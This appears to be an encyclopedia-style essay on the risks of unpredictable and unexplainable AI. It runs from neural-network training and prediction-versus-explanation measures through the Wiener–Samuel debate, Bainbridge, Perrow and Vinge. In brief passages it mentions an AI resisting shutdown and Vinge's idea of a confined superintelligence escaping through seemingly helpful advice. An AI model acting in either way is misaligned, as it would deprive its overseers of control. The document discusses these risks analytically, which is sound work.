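# Unpredictable and unexplainable AI as a source of risk to society

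## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable or unexplainable

One argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is that the most capable systems behave in ways that people can neither predict nor explain. A society that comes to depend on such systems could suffer serious harm from them without foreseeing it or knowing how to stop it. Unlike most warnings about AI, this argument does not assume that someone wants to do damage or that the harm would come from a particular accident that engineers could identify and guard against.

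Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a version of this risk at a conference on bank regulation in July 2025. Asked what kept him up at night, he listed three worries, recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). The first two were an adversary who misuses a very powerful AI and an AI that resists being switched off. The third was that, without either of these, people would come to rely on models that are much smarter than they are and that they cannot really understand, and society would veer off in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". Altman found this harder to imagine than the other two, but quite scary.

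"Unpredictable" and "unexplainable" each cover several conditions, some of them harmless. The strength of the argument that such AI puts society at risk depends on which conditions its defenders mean. One example, a bank that uses AI to approve or refuse loans, is enough to show how these conditions differ.

### How training produces a network

The older way for a bank to automate lending was to write a scorecard that added points for income, subtracted points for a missed payment, and approved applicants above a certain total. Any clerk could read the card and see why an applicant had failed. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, is not written out rule by rule like this.

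Suppose the bank describes each applicant with a hundred numbers, such as income, age and existing debts. The network is a long calculation that turns these numbers into an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. It consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. With two layers of fifty neurons each between the application and the final estimate, the network has 7,550 weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first estimates are useless.

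The bank also has records of past loans, including which borrowers repaid. A training program feeds in a record, compares the network's estimate with what happened, and expresses the gap as a single number, the error. For each weight, the program uses calculus to find the direction in which a tiny change would shrink the error, then moves the weight a small step that way. Each weight $w$ becomes $w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $E$ is the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the estimates are good. Nobody has written a rule that, say, three recent changes of address matter more for applicants under thirty. If the finished network follows such a rule, it is because the rule happened to reduce the error, and the rule is encoded somewhere across thousands of weights with nothing to identify it.

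Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come from the same procedure at a much larger scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, developers adjust billions or trillions of weights. They first train the model on enormous amounts of data, typically to predict the next word of a text, and then reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

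People still choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of error. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as "grown". It argues that in conventional engineering the design dictates what each part does, whereas the developers of a model have no complete blueprint of its internal logic, which makes its behaviour less predictable.

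The measure of error can also miss much of what the developers want. The bank knows how its past borrowers repaid, but not how the applicants it turned away would have, so the training doesn't test whether the network treats similar applicants sensibly.

### What people can and cannot predict

The hardest thing to predict is a system's exact action, such as whether the network will approve a particular applicant. Anyone with a copy can enter the form and see the answer, but that is running the system rather than predicting it, and it helps only with forms that somebody has thought to try. A person who studies the 7,550 weights without running the network will not be able to work out the answer. For an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision, even a copy is of limited use, because each input depends on how other people and programs responded to the last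 action.

Outcomes can be easier to predict than individual decisions. The bank may be confident that the network will keep losses on bad loans below a target, because training pushed it towards that goal, without being able to predict which applicants it will approve. Chess programs are the standard example. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew that it would play to win but not which move it would make next.

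The bank can also predict frequencies. It sets aside ten thousand old applications, runs the network on them, and finds that the network approves, say, 60 percent, and that 4 percent of those approvals are bad loans. Next month's figures should be similar, provided the new applicants resemble the old ones.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability by the first of these tests alone, as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" the specific actions a system will take to reach its goals. People may still be able to predict the overall result of an unpredictable system, or make statistical forecasts that beat chance. This definition is easy to satisfy, even for a harmless chess program, so meeting it is weak grounds for alarm. People also often want AI because they cannot work out its answers themselves, and a system whose every output they could foresee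 would save them very little work. The argument that unpredictable AI is a risk to society requires that people also fail to predict outcomes or frequencies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment on language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice and promoting conspiracy theories. They scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have badly underestimated how often they made errors.

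An average can also hide whether a system's mistakes are predictable, which is what a bank most needs to know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper, describes imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed 62.5 percent of the time. One car does worse as the road gets more winding, so its passengers can anticipate failures and stay at home. Another fails in no pattern that a simple formula can capture. Two loan networks could differ in the same way. If one makes nearly all its mistakes on self-employed applicants, the bank can send those applications to a human, but if the other's mistakes are scattered, the bank can't tell which applications need review.

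*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns this into a measure:

$$Q=\min_{\hat p\in F_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v)\big]$$

Here $i$ is the input (an application), $s$ the system and $u$ the user. $V$ is whether the result will be good, and $\hat p$ is a forecaster's probability that it will be. $S$ is a penalty for the distance between the forecast and what happened, $v$. The minimum runs over $F_b$, the forecasters available on a budget $b$, so $Q$ is the average penalty for the best of them. Suppose the network's decisions are right 70 percent of the time and nothing distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones. The best forecast is then 0.7 every time. If the penalty is the squared error, its average is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 for a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 0.5.

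Under this formula, a network that was always wrong would get a perfect score of zero, so a predictable network is not necessarily a good one. Unpredictability also depends partly on the observer, because a better forecaster or a bigger budget can lower $Q$ without any change to the network. The time horizon matters too, since forecasting whether one decision will be sound is a different problem from forecasting how five years of automated lending will affect a town.

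### Missing explanations and incomprehensible ones

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant and she asks why. The bank could give her all hundred input numbers and all 7,550 weights. This account is exact, and she could reproduce the refusal from it with a calculator, but it wouldn't help her understand the decision because it is only a copy of the network. The bank could instead tell her that her income and debts settled the matter. She would understand that, but it may be untrue, because the other 98 numbers also contributed and the answer could have been different without them. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this dilemma using the example of a mortgage lender.

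Yampolskiy applies "unexplainability" to any decision that has no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable. It is more useful to distinguish unexplained decisions, for which nobody has an accurate account of why the system made them, from incomprehensible ones, which have an accurate account that people cannot follow. A chess program that gives up its queen can justify the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, and a strong player can check the sequence. In certain endgames, however, computers have found forced wins more than five hundred moves long. Every move is provably right, but grandmasters who play through them cannot say what most of the moves are for.

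Yampolskiy uses a counting argument to show that even an advanced system could not always find a shorter explanation that loses nothing. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits but only $2^N-1$ shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a decision and everything that led to it amount to one long string, some decisions will have no exact explanation shorter than the full record. The counting is correct, but it shows only that such cases exist. A network fitted to real regularities in how people repay their debts is not a random string, and much of it may compress well.

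People also don't demand complete accuracy from explanations elsewhere. A bank can tell a rejected applicant, "With 3,000 more in income you would have been approved." This explanation is short, the bank can confirm it by running the network again, and the applicant can act on it. A regulator who wants to know how the network treats everyone else would need far more.

If a language model handles the loans, it will give fluent reasons for a refusal on request, but the refusal may still be unexplained. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that such models can imitate the explanations people give without reporting what actually led to the output.

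Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice if someone could understand it but its users cannot, for instance because they lack the training, there are too many weights to go through, or the developer replaces the model before anyone has finished examining it. A system is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify, or because it rewrites its own program as it runs. Wood and Rebera place virtually all systems trained on large datasets in both groups.

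The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about principle is weaker because it rests partly on the need for mathematics that nobody knows yet, which someone could later discover. The small loan network is a black box to the loan officer, who sees only its inputs and outputs, but a patient researcher might well work out what it does. For the largest models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that interpretability, the research that tries to explain models from their internal workings, still relies on major simplifying assumptions.

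### Prediction without explanation, and the reverse

Being able to explain a system is different from being able to predict it. Meteorologists understand atmospheric physics well enough to explain much of last week's storm, but their day-by-day forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks because small errors in the starting measurements grow. Anaesthetists can predict with great confidence that a given dose of gas will put a patient under, though pharmacologists still argue about how the gas does it. If a bank decided loans by tossing a coin, anyone could explain the procedure but nobody could predict a single decision. If it used a well-tested neural network instead, it could predict the decisions much better but might still be unable to explain how the network made them.

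*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that prediction matters more than explanation, so when a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, whether someone could have anticipated the failure matters more than explaining it afterwards. That seems right for a bank in ordinary times. But the anaesthetist trusts the record because tomorrow's patients have much the same bodies as yesterday's, whereas a recession, or a new kind of job that appears nowhere in the bank's files, breaks the link between past frequencies and future ones. An explanation of how the network reaches its estimates could then help the bank judge whether the old figures still apply, but the bank does not have one.

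### What reliance adds

Writers on AI safety commonly sort dangers by who or what is at fault. Misuse risk is harm from people who deliberately use AI to do damage, such as a fraudster who uses a model to forge payslips for a loan application. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend, such as a lender's model that rejects every applicant with a hyphenated surname. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes the setting in which people and institutions act, with no single culprit or fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed this category for dangers that fit neither of the others, and the argument about unpredictable and unexplainable systems mostly concerns structural risk.

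An opaque system becomes this kind of danger through reliance, when people or institutions can no longer do without it or can no longer check it. As long as someone can switch the system off, a surprise leads to one round of bad decisions. Wood and Rebera illustrate this with security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same software is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets beyond radio range, nobody may be able to stop the mistake.

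In that example, the system's autonomy prevents people from switching it off. Reliance can make switching a system off impractical even if it has no autonomy. In the first year, the bank's loan officers review every decision and overrule some. The bank then compares results, finds that the overruled cases lose money, and stops the overruling. The officers leave, and nobody updates the old scorecard. Five years later, the bank can still switch the system off, but it would have to stop lending if it did.

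Altman told a similar story about chess. For a while after Deep Blue, a human choosing among a computer's suggestions played better than the computer alone, but the programs eventually became so strong that the human's choices only made the play worse. This phase lasted for years, rather than the two or three months Altman remembered, and mixed teams were still winning open tournaments in 2005. Altman said that even if handing over a decision is right in each case, society will still have moved much of its decision-making to systems it does not fully understand. Competition also encourages this shift. In the Federal Reserve transcript, Altman also recalls someone telling him that a bank that declined to adopt AI risked going out of business.

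Switching off a system is even harder when many institutions depend on it. A small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a fault in one of them can spread to everything built on it. Repairing a model after release disrupts the operations that use it, so an operator who discovers a fault has to weigh the harm it does against the disruption of stopping.

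## Early warnings about programs that people do not understand, 1950 to 1984

The oldest argument against worrying about unpredictable machines comes from notes that the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the Engine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every machine, the people who write a machine's instructions should be able to predict what it will do.

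In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought Lovelace's supporters wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A person can memorise the rules of chess without knowing how most games will go, and a programmer can likewise know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will produce.

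This surprise is fairly mild, since Turing could have avoided it by redoing the sum slowly. Later in the paper he described one that is harder to avoid. He proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it with rewards and punishments. He wrote that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing mentioned this as a feature of learning machines, not as a danger.

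### A program that beat its programmer

By 1959, people had a working example to argue about. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had spent years of his spare time teaching a computer to play checkers (draughts), and he described the results that year in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

No computer could play checkers by trying everything. Samuel estimated that a full search would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves, which would take $10^{21}$ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three and further if a capture was pending, and gave each position it reached a score:

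$$S = P + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i f_i$$

$P$ is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each $f_i$ measures a feature of the board, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. The program then worked backwards from these scores, on the assumption that it would always pick the best move for itself and its opponent would always pick the worst move for the program. It played the move with the highest resulting score.

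Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not know how much each one mattered, or in some cases whether it was good or bad to have. To find out, he made two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, play against each other. Alpha adjusted the weights it gave the features after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game.

The adjustment relied on scores being more accurate when the program looked further ahead. On each turn Alpha saved its score for the current board. On the next turn it compared that score with a new one, reached by looking ahead from the new position. If the saved score was 4 and the new one was 10, the first had been too low, so the features that had raised it needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. If the score had dropped, the opposite applied. The program kept a running record of how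 well each feature's contribution matched the direction of these errors, and it set the weights from that record.

The program also replaced features that did little. After each move, it marked the feature with the weakest record. A feature with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place. When Alpha won a game, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. When Alpha had lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the weights were mediocre but small changes could not improve them.

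Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of its first test. By the twenty-eighth, people who saw it play described it as better than average, although its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost first place and later regained it with their signs reversed, so a feature that had counted in the program's favour now counted against it. Samuel made the learning procedure more stable for a second test, in which 13 or 14 games of play showed that many of the program's initial signs were wrong.

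Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to beat the person who had programmed it. He was no expert at checkers, which makes the result less impressive. After 28 games, one version still had not learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a corner where it is hard to trap. In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much stronger program that still could not outplay masters.

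Samuel could inspect his checkers program, which printed its leading features and their weights at regular intervals. But he could not predict which features would end up with the most weight or, without repeating the whole search, which move the program would make next. He could predict the outcome of a game fairly well, since for a while he kept losing to the program.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) treated Samuel's program as evidence against Lovelace's view, which he thought most of the public still held. He wrote that people who believed nothing could come out of a machine except what someone had put in also tended to believe that its makers could interfere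 with it at any time, and he rejected both beliefs.

He began with machines that learn. A programmer who gives a machine a fixed way of valuing moves knows how it chooses among them. But once the machine revises those values from its own record of games, its designer and operator no longer effectively understand many of the steps it takes to reach a conclusion. They may then fail to foresee a harmful side effect in time to prevent it.

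Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to work out any part of a machine's behaviour, but this could happen after the machine had finished the job, or generations afterwards. A driver who needs a second to react may hit the wall before touching the brake, however well he understands cars. In the same way, people could be free to criticise a machine but do so too late for it to matter.

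Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is useless to someone who doesn't know when to do it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nerves that carry signals about the position of the limbs. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he can't feel that he is starting to fall. Wiener concluded that to avoid disaster, people's understanding of their machines must develop at the same pace as the machines' performance.

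One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the factory makes a million bottles a month, customers buy 400,000, and the owner sees the sales figures only after six months. By then there are 3.6 million unsold bottles and the owner is bankrupt. The owner could have stopped production at any time during those months, but didn't have the information that would have shown a reason to.

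The factory is an odd example for a paper about learning machines, because it is easy to understand. But it shows that the argument about information holds even for simple machines. Opacity makes the problem worse, because an owner who cannot follow what a system is doing may not know which figures to ask for.

The second example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. Samuel's program learned by playing thousands of moves, but this machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The designers would have to train it on war games, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. If the rules gave a point for every enemy missile site destroyed, took one away for every site lost, and left out cities, the machine could learn a policy that won by twelve points to seven and killed everyone in both countries.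 Wiener called such a result a "nominal victory on points", won at the cost of everything the country cared about.

The fault here lies in the scoring rules, so a transparent machine with the same rules would share it. Wiener connected this problem to people's ability to follow what a machine is doing. People who can follow its progress and step in will notice a badly described purpose and correct it. But if the machine acts too fast or too obscurely for that, Wiener warned, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

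### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

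Samuel was in a good position to say this, since Wiener's main example was Samuel's own program. He explained his view more fully to the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*. He said the computer beat him using no information or technique that people lacked. It had a perfect memory, made no slips, and in a few seconds could carry out a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected programs that modified their own rules and machines that designed more powerful machines. But he said none of them could do anything until someone had shown them how to proceed, and people would need still greater understanding to learn how to show them.

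Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. Researchers were already building small networks whose connections grew stronger after successful responses. He thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He said the odds would improve only as people came to understand thinking better, and that their control over the machine would grow by the same amount.

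Wiener answered the point about intentions in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He granted that Samuel, as the designer, had in one sense built all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it, but argued that Samuel had not necessarily foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble winning. Wiener also reported that Samuel began beating the program again after a little more instruction and practice.

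By then Wiener was directing much of his criticism at people. He wrote about "gadget worshipers", who admire machines for being faster and more accurate than people. He wrote that they may also want to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by handing it to a device that they cannot fully understand but that looks objective. He also warned against relying on fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, so that a pump, for example, empties itself when it breaks down instead of exploding. An engineer can design one only for a danger that somebody has already recognised.

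U.S. News & World Report interviewed Norbert Wiener for *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in February 1964, a month before he died. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that they might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He guessed that people used computers intelligently in 10 percent of cases, and that in many of the others they were trying to buy intelligence that wasn't there. If people left everything to the machine and came to grief, he said, that would be suicide, not murder by machine.

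Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. When the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked him for comments, Samuel (1981) replied that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. In one draft, Samuel accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings", although Wiener himself had spent his last months blaming human laziness. Samuel's 1984 comments on three of Wiener's earlier articles were kinder. He wrote that some of Wiener's concerns about automated factories had been unnecessary, or that perhaps the warnings had helped people avoid the trouble.

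### What each man got right

Samuel was right that the program's goal came from him, and that a machine needs no will of its own to do what it does. He was also right about his own program, which was readable and easy to stop. Wiener understated the gap between losing to a program at checkers and losing control of it when he wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

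But Samuel's reply does not answer the war game example. The launching machine also has no will, and it follows rules that its programmers specified for a purpose they chose. Samuel could be right about intentions and the cities would still be destroyed. Wiener's argument required only that the programmers had not foreseen what their own rules would lead to, and Samuel's experience with checkers supported Wiener on that point.

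Wiener and Samuel did agree that people control a machine to the extent that they understand it. Wiener believed people would have to work to keep their understanding level with the machines, but Samuel thought this would happen by itself, because nobody could build a clever machine without understanding even more than the machine did. He summed this up in a paradox he was still quoting two decades later, that to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine".

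Samuel was wrong about this, because today's developers train very capable neural networks without knowing how the finished networks work. His 1959 paper described two approaches to machine learning. In the "neural-net approach", a randomly connected network learns from reward and punishment. In his own approach, the designer builds a structure to learn particular things. Samuel chose the second because he thought it was much more efficient, which was true with the computers of 1959.

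For a long time his confidence did no harm, because machines hardly learned. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) complained that learning was still not noticeable in most AI systems, that textbooks were still describing his work of twenty years before, and that his predictions about AI had "completely missed the mark". Wiener's learning machines had not arrived, but people were already losing their understanding of machines that did not learn.

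### Weizenbaum and the programs nobody could change

In the early 1960s, critics worried about what people would hand over to computers, even when the programs were simple. Burck describes an article in *Science* by David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who feared that a computer's neat, unhesitating answers would tempt people to skip value judgements. For example, a planner might let a program route a highway from physical data alone, without considering how ugly the result would be. Burck thought they were one-sided. He argued that most computers belonged to businesses, and that a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors.

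That is a fair point about machines that give bad answers. But if the machine's answers are usually better than the manager's, competition pushes companies to use it, as with the bank that feels it must adopt AI to survive.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the best-known case that people already relied too much on programs they did not understand. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily they confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on "incomprehensible programs", in which he quoted Wiener's warning that understanding might come too late. He said that what Wiener had described as a possibility had long since happened.

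Weizenbaum was writing mostly about programs that people had written by hand. A team works on a large system for years, and by the time it is in use, many of the original programmers have left. Their successors fix each fault with a patch that works in the cases they can think of. After enough patches, nobody may be able to explain why the system works or predict what it will do in an unusual case. Weizenbaum contrasted such systems with programs based on a strong theory, such as one that does algebra, where a person can check a doubtful answer against the mathematics. He thought most of the largest and most important programs had no such theory.

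Weizenbaum concluded that organisations were making decisions by criteria that nobody knew any longer. Nobody dared to change those criteria either, because a substantial change to a system that no one understands is likely to break it, perhaps beyond repair. Such systems could therefore only grow, and people came to depend on them more as they grew. Wiener's owner could at least have stopped the bottle factory once the sales figures arrived, whereas Weizenbaum's managers may know that something is wrong and still be afraid to change the system.

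His examples from the Vietnam War are less convincing. When the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, officials had Pentagon computers turn the true strike reports into false ones, and leaders who read the printouts believed them. This shows how much authority printouts had, but the program was used to lie by somebody who understood it very well.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. He objected to its rhetoric and political assumptions again in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). A more practical objection is that people stop understanding these programs because they neglect them. People wrote the programs' instructions, so a company willing to pay for documentation and rewriting can recover much of the lost understanding. This remedy does not work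 for a neural network that the company never understood.

### Bainbridge on the people left in the control room

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why it may not help a company to keep an expert on hand for emergencies in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who run automated factories, power stations and aircraft.

She wrote that designers automate a process partly because they regard human operators as slow and unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Usually this means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The designer can add an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

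Taking over is harder still. An operator who controls a plant by hand every day knows how it responds and can correct it with a few small adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overcorrects, waits to see what happens, and corrects again. He also needs to know what the plant is doing when the automatic control fails. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there is no time to do this. The automatic control may also have hidden a slow fault by compensating for it until it no longer could, so that the plant is already far from normal when the operator takes over.

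The first generation of operators would manage better than later ones because they had learned to run the plant by hand and still relied on that skill. The bank has the same problem, since anyone who replaces the first loan officers has only ever watched the network. This is one reason researchers now look for lost skills among people who work with AI.

Bainbridge also saw that practice cannot prepare a person to supervise every computer. She called it an impossible task to supervise one that makes decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, or weigh them faster. The supervisor cannot check its decisions in time, so he can only judge whether the results look acceptable. When he disagrees with the computer, he has no good grounds for preferring his own judgement, since the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

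She recommended regular periods of manual control and training on simulators, but acknowledged their limits, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to do anything, though a company might see that as a reason to cut training first.

### Perrow and accidents that nobody could foresee

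Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that even skilled and alert operators would fail in some systems. He developed the idea from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984).

The accident began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance blocked their water. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed the valve as closed, because the light registered the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators believed that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Coolant escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

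None of these faults was remarkable by itself. Someone at the plant or its manufacturer understood each part involved, but nobody understood in time how the faults had combined. Perrow argued that such accidents come from two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, one part can affect another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

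A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can work around a department's timetabling mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear power stations are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that they would therefore have occasional accidents from failures that interacted in ways nobody had anticipated. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He also argued that no organisation can fully manage both properties, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow a central plan without delay.

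Adding safety devices may not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the others. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would have kept aircraft and chemical plants, which he also considered complex and tightly coupled, because their accidents did less harm or their benefits were harder to replace.

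Perrow's theory matters to the argument about AI because it holds that a system can be unpredictable even when people understand each of its components. An engineer could explain every program in a network of fast trading systems and still not foresee what they would do together. That possibility became hard to dismiss after the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010.

Perrow's theory is weakened by his lack of a scale for complexity or coupling. He placed each industry on his chart by judgement, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. His leading case, Three Mile Island, is also open to dispute. Eighteen months before that accident, in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but they noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes,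 and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it failed to do so in time. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later argued from this history that Three Mile Island was an ordinary failure to learn from a warning.

The most direct reply to Perrow came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that looked for organisations running dangerous, complicated technology with very few serious accidents. In a 1987 article, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, which by Perrow's reasoning should end in disaster. Jets land within about a minute of each other on a short, crowded deck, among fuel and weapons. Many crew members are barely twenty, and much of the crew changes every year or so.

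The Berkeley group found that the crews combined central discipline with local judgement. In quiet periods they followed rank and written procedure. When the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who saw something wrong on the deck could stop a landing. Several people checked each step independently, and the crews trained constantly. The researchers came to call such bodies high-reliability organisations, and they also applied the term to air traffic control and a well-run Californian nuclear plant.

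The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to favour the high-reliability view, but he found many close calls of Perrow's kind. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at airfields across the region. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, so pilots ran to launch nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

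None of these episodes led to an accidental nuclear detonation or launch, so both sides could claim some support. The carriers do show that Perrow was too quick to call his two styles of management incompatible, but their crews had advantages that the users of an opaque system lack. The crews knew their equipment thoroughly and practised the same operation thousands of times. Everyone on deck could also recognise a bad landing within seconds, while a bank may not find out for years that it has approved the wrong loans.

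## Proofs that a smarter system cannot be predicted, and their limits, 1993 to 2025

Wiener feared that people would understand their machines too late, but he thought they could keep up if they worked at it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, came to believe that people could not keep up beyond a certain point. He first met the problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making AI pursue the goals people intend, quotes his account of the attempt. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

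In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought this intelligence would speed up progress, partly by designing still more intelligent successors, until "our models must be discarded". He called this point the Singularity, and wrote that science fiction writers who extrapolated carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

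Yet Vinge himself made predictions about superhuman systems. He argued that nobody could safely confine a mind that thought a million times faster than its captors, because over what it experienced as years it would come up with helpful advice that incidentally set it free. He also expected that rules strict enough to make such a mind safe would make it less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous versions.

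Yampolskiy quotes replies by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that people could predict more. Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought that if there were several competing ones, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that people could forecast the eventual state of the world from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, since it would have the power to rearrange the world to suit those values. That works only if the builders give the system the values they intend.

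### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave the best-known answer to Vinge. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagined Garry Kasparov playing chess against a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too poor a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both men, the one he himself thought best. His belief that Kasparov was the better player therefore did not change which moves he predicted, but it did lead him to predict that Kasparov would win.

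His other example was a friend driving him to the airport through a city he did not know. He could not predict which way the friend would turn at any junction, but he was confident that they would reach the airport.

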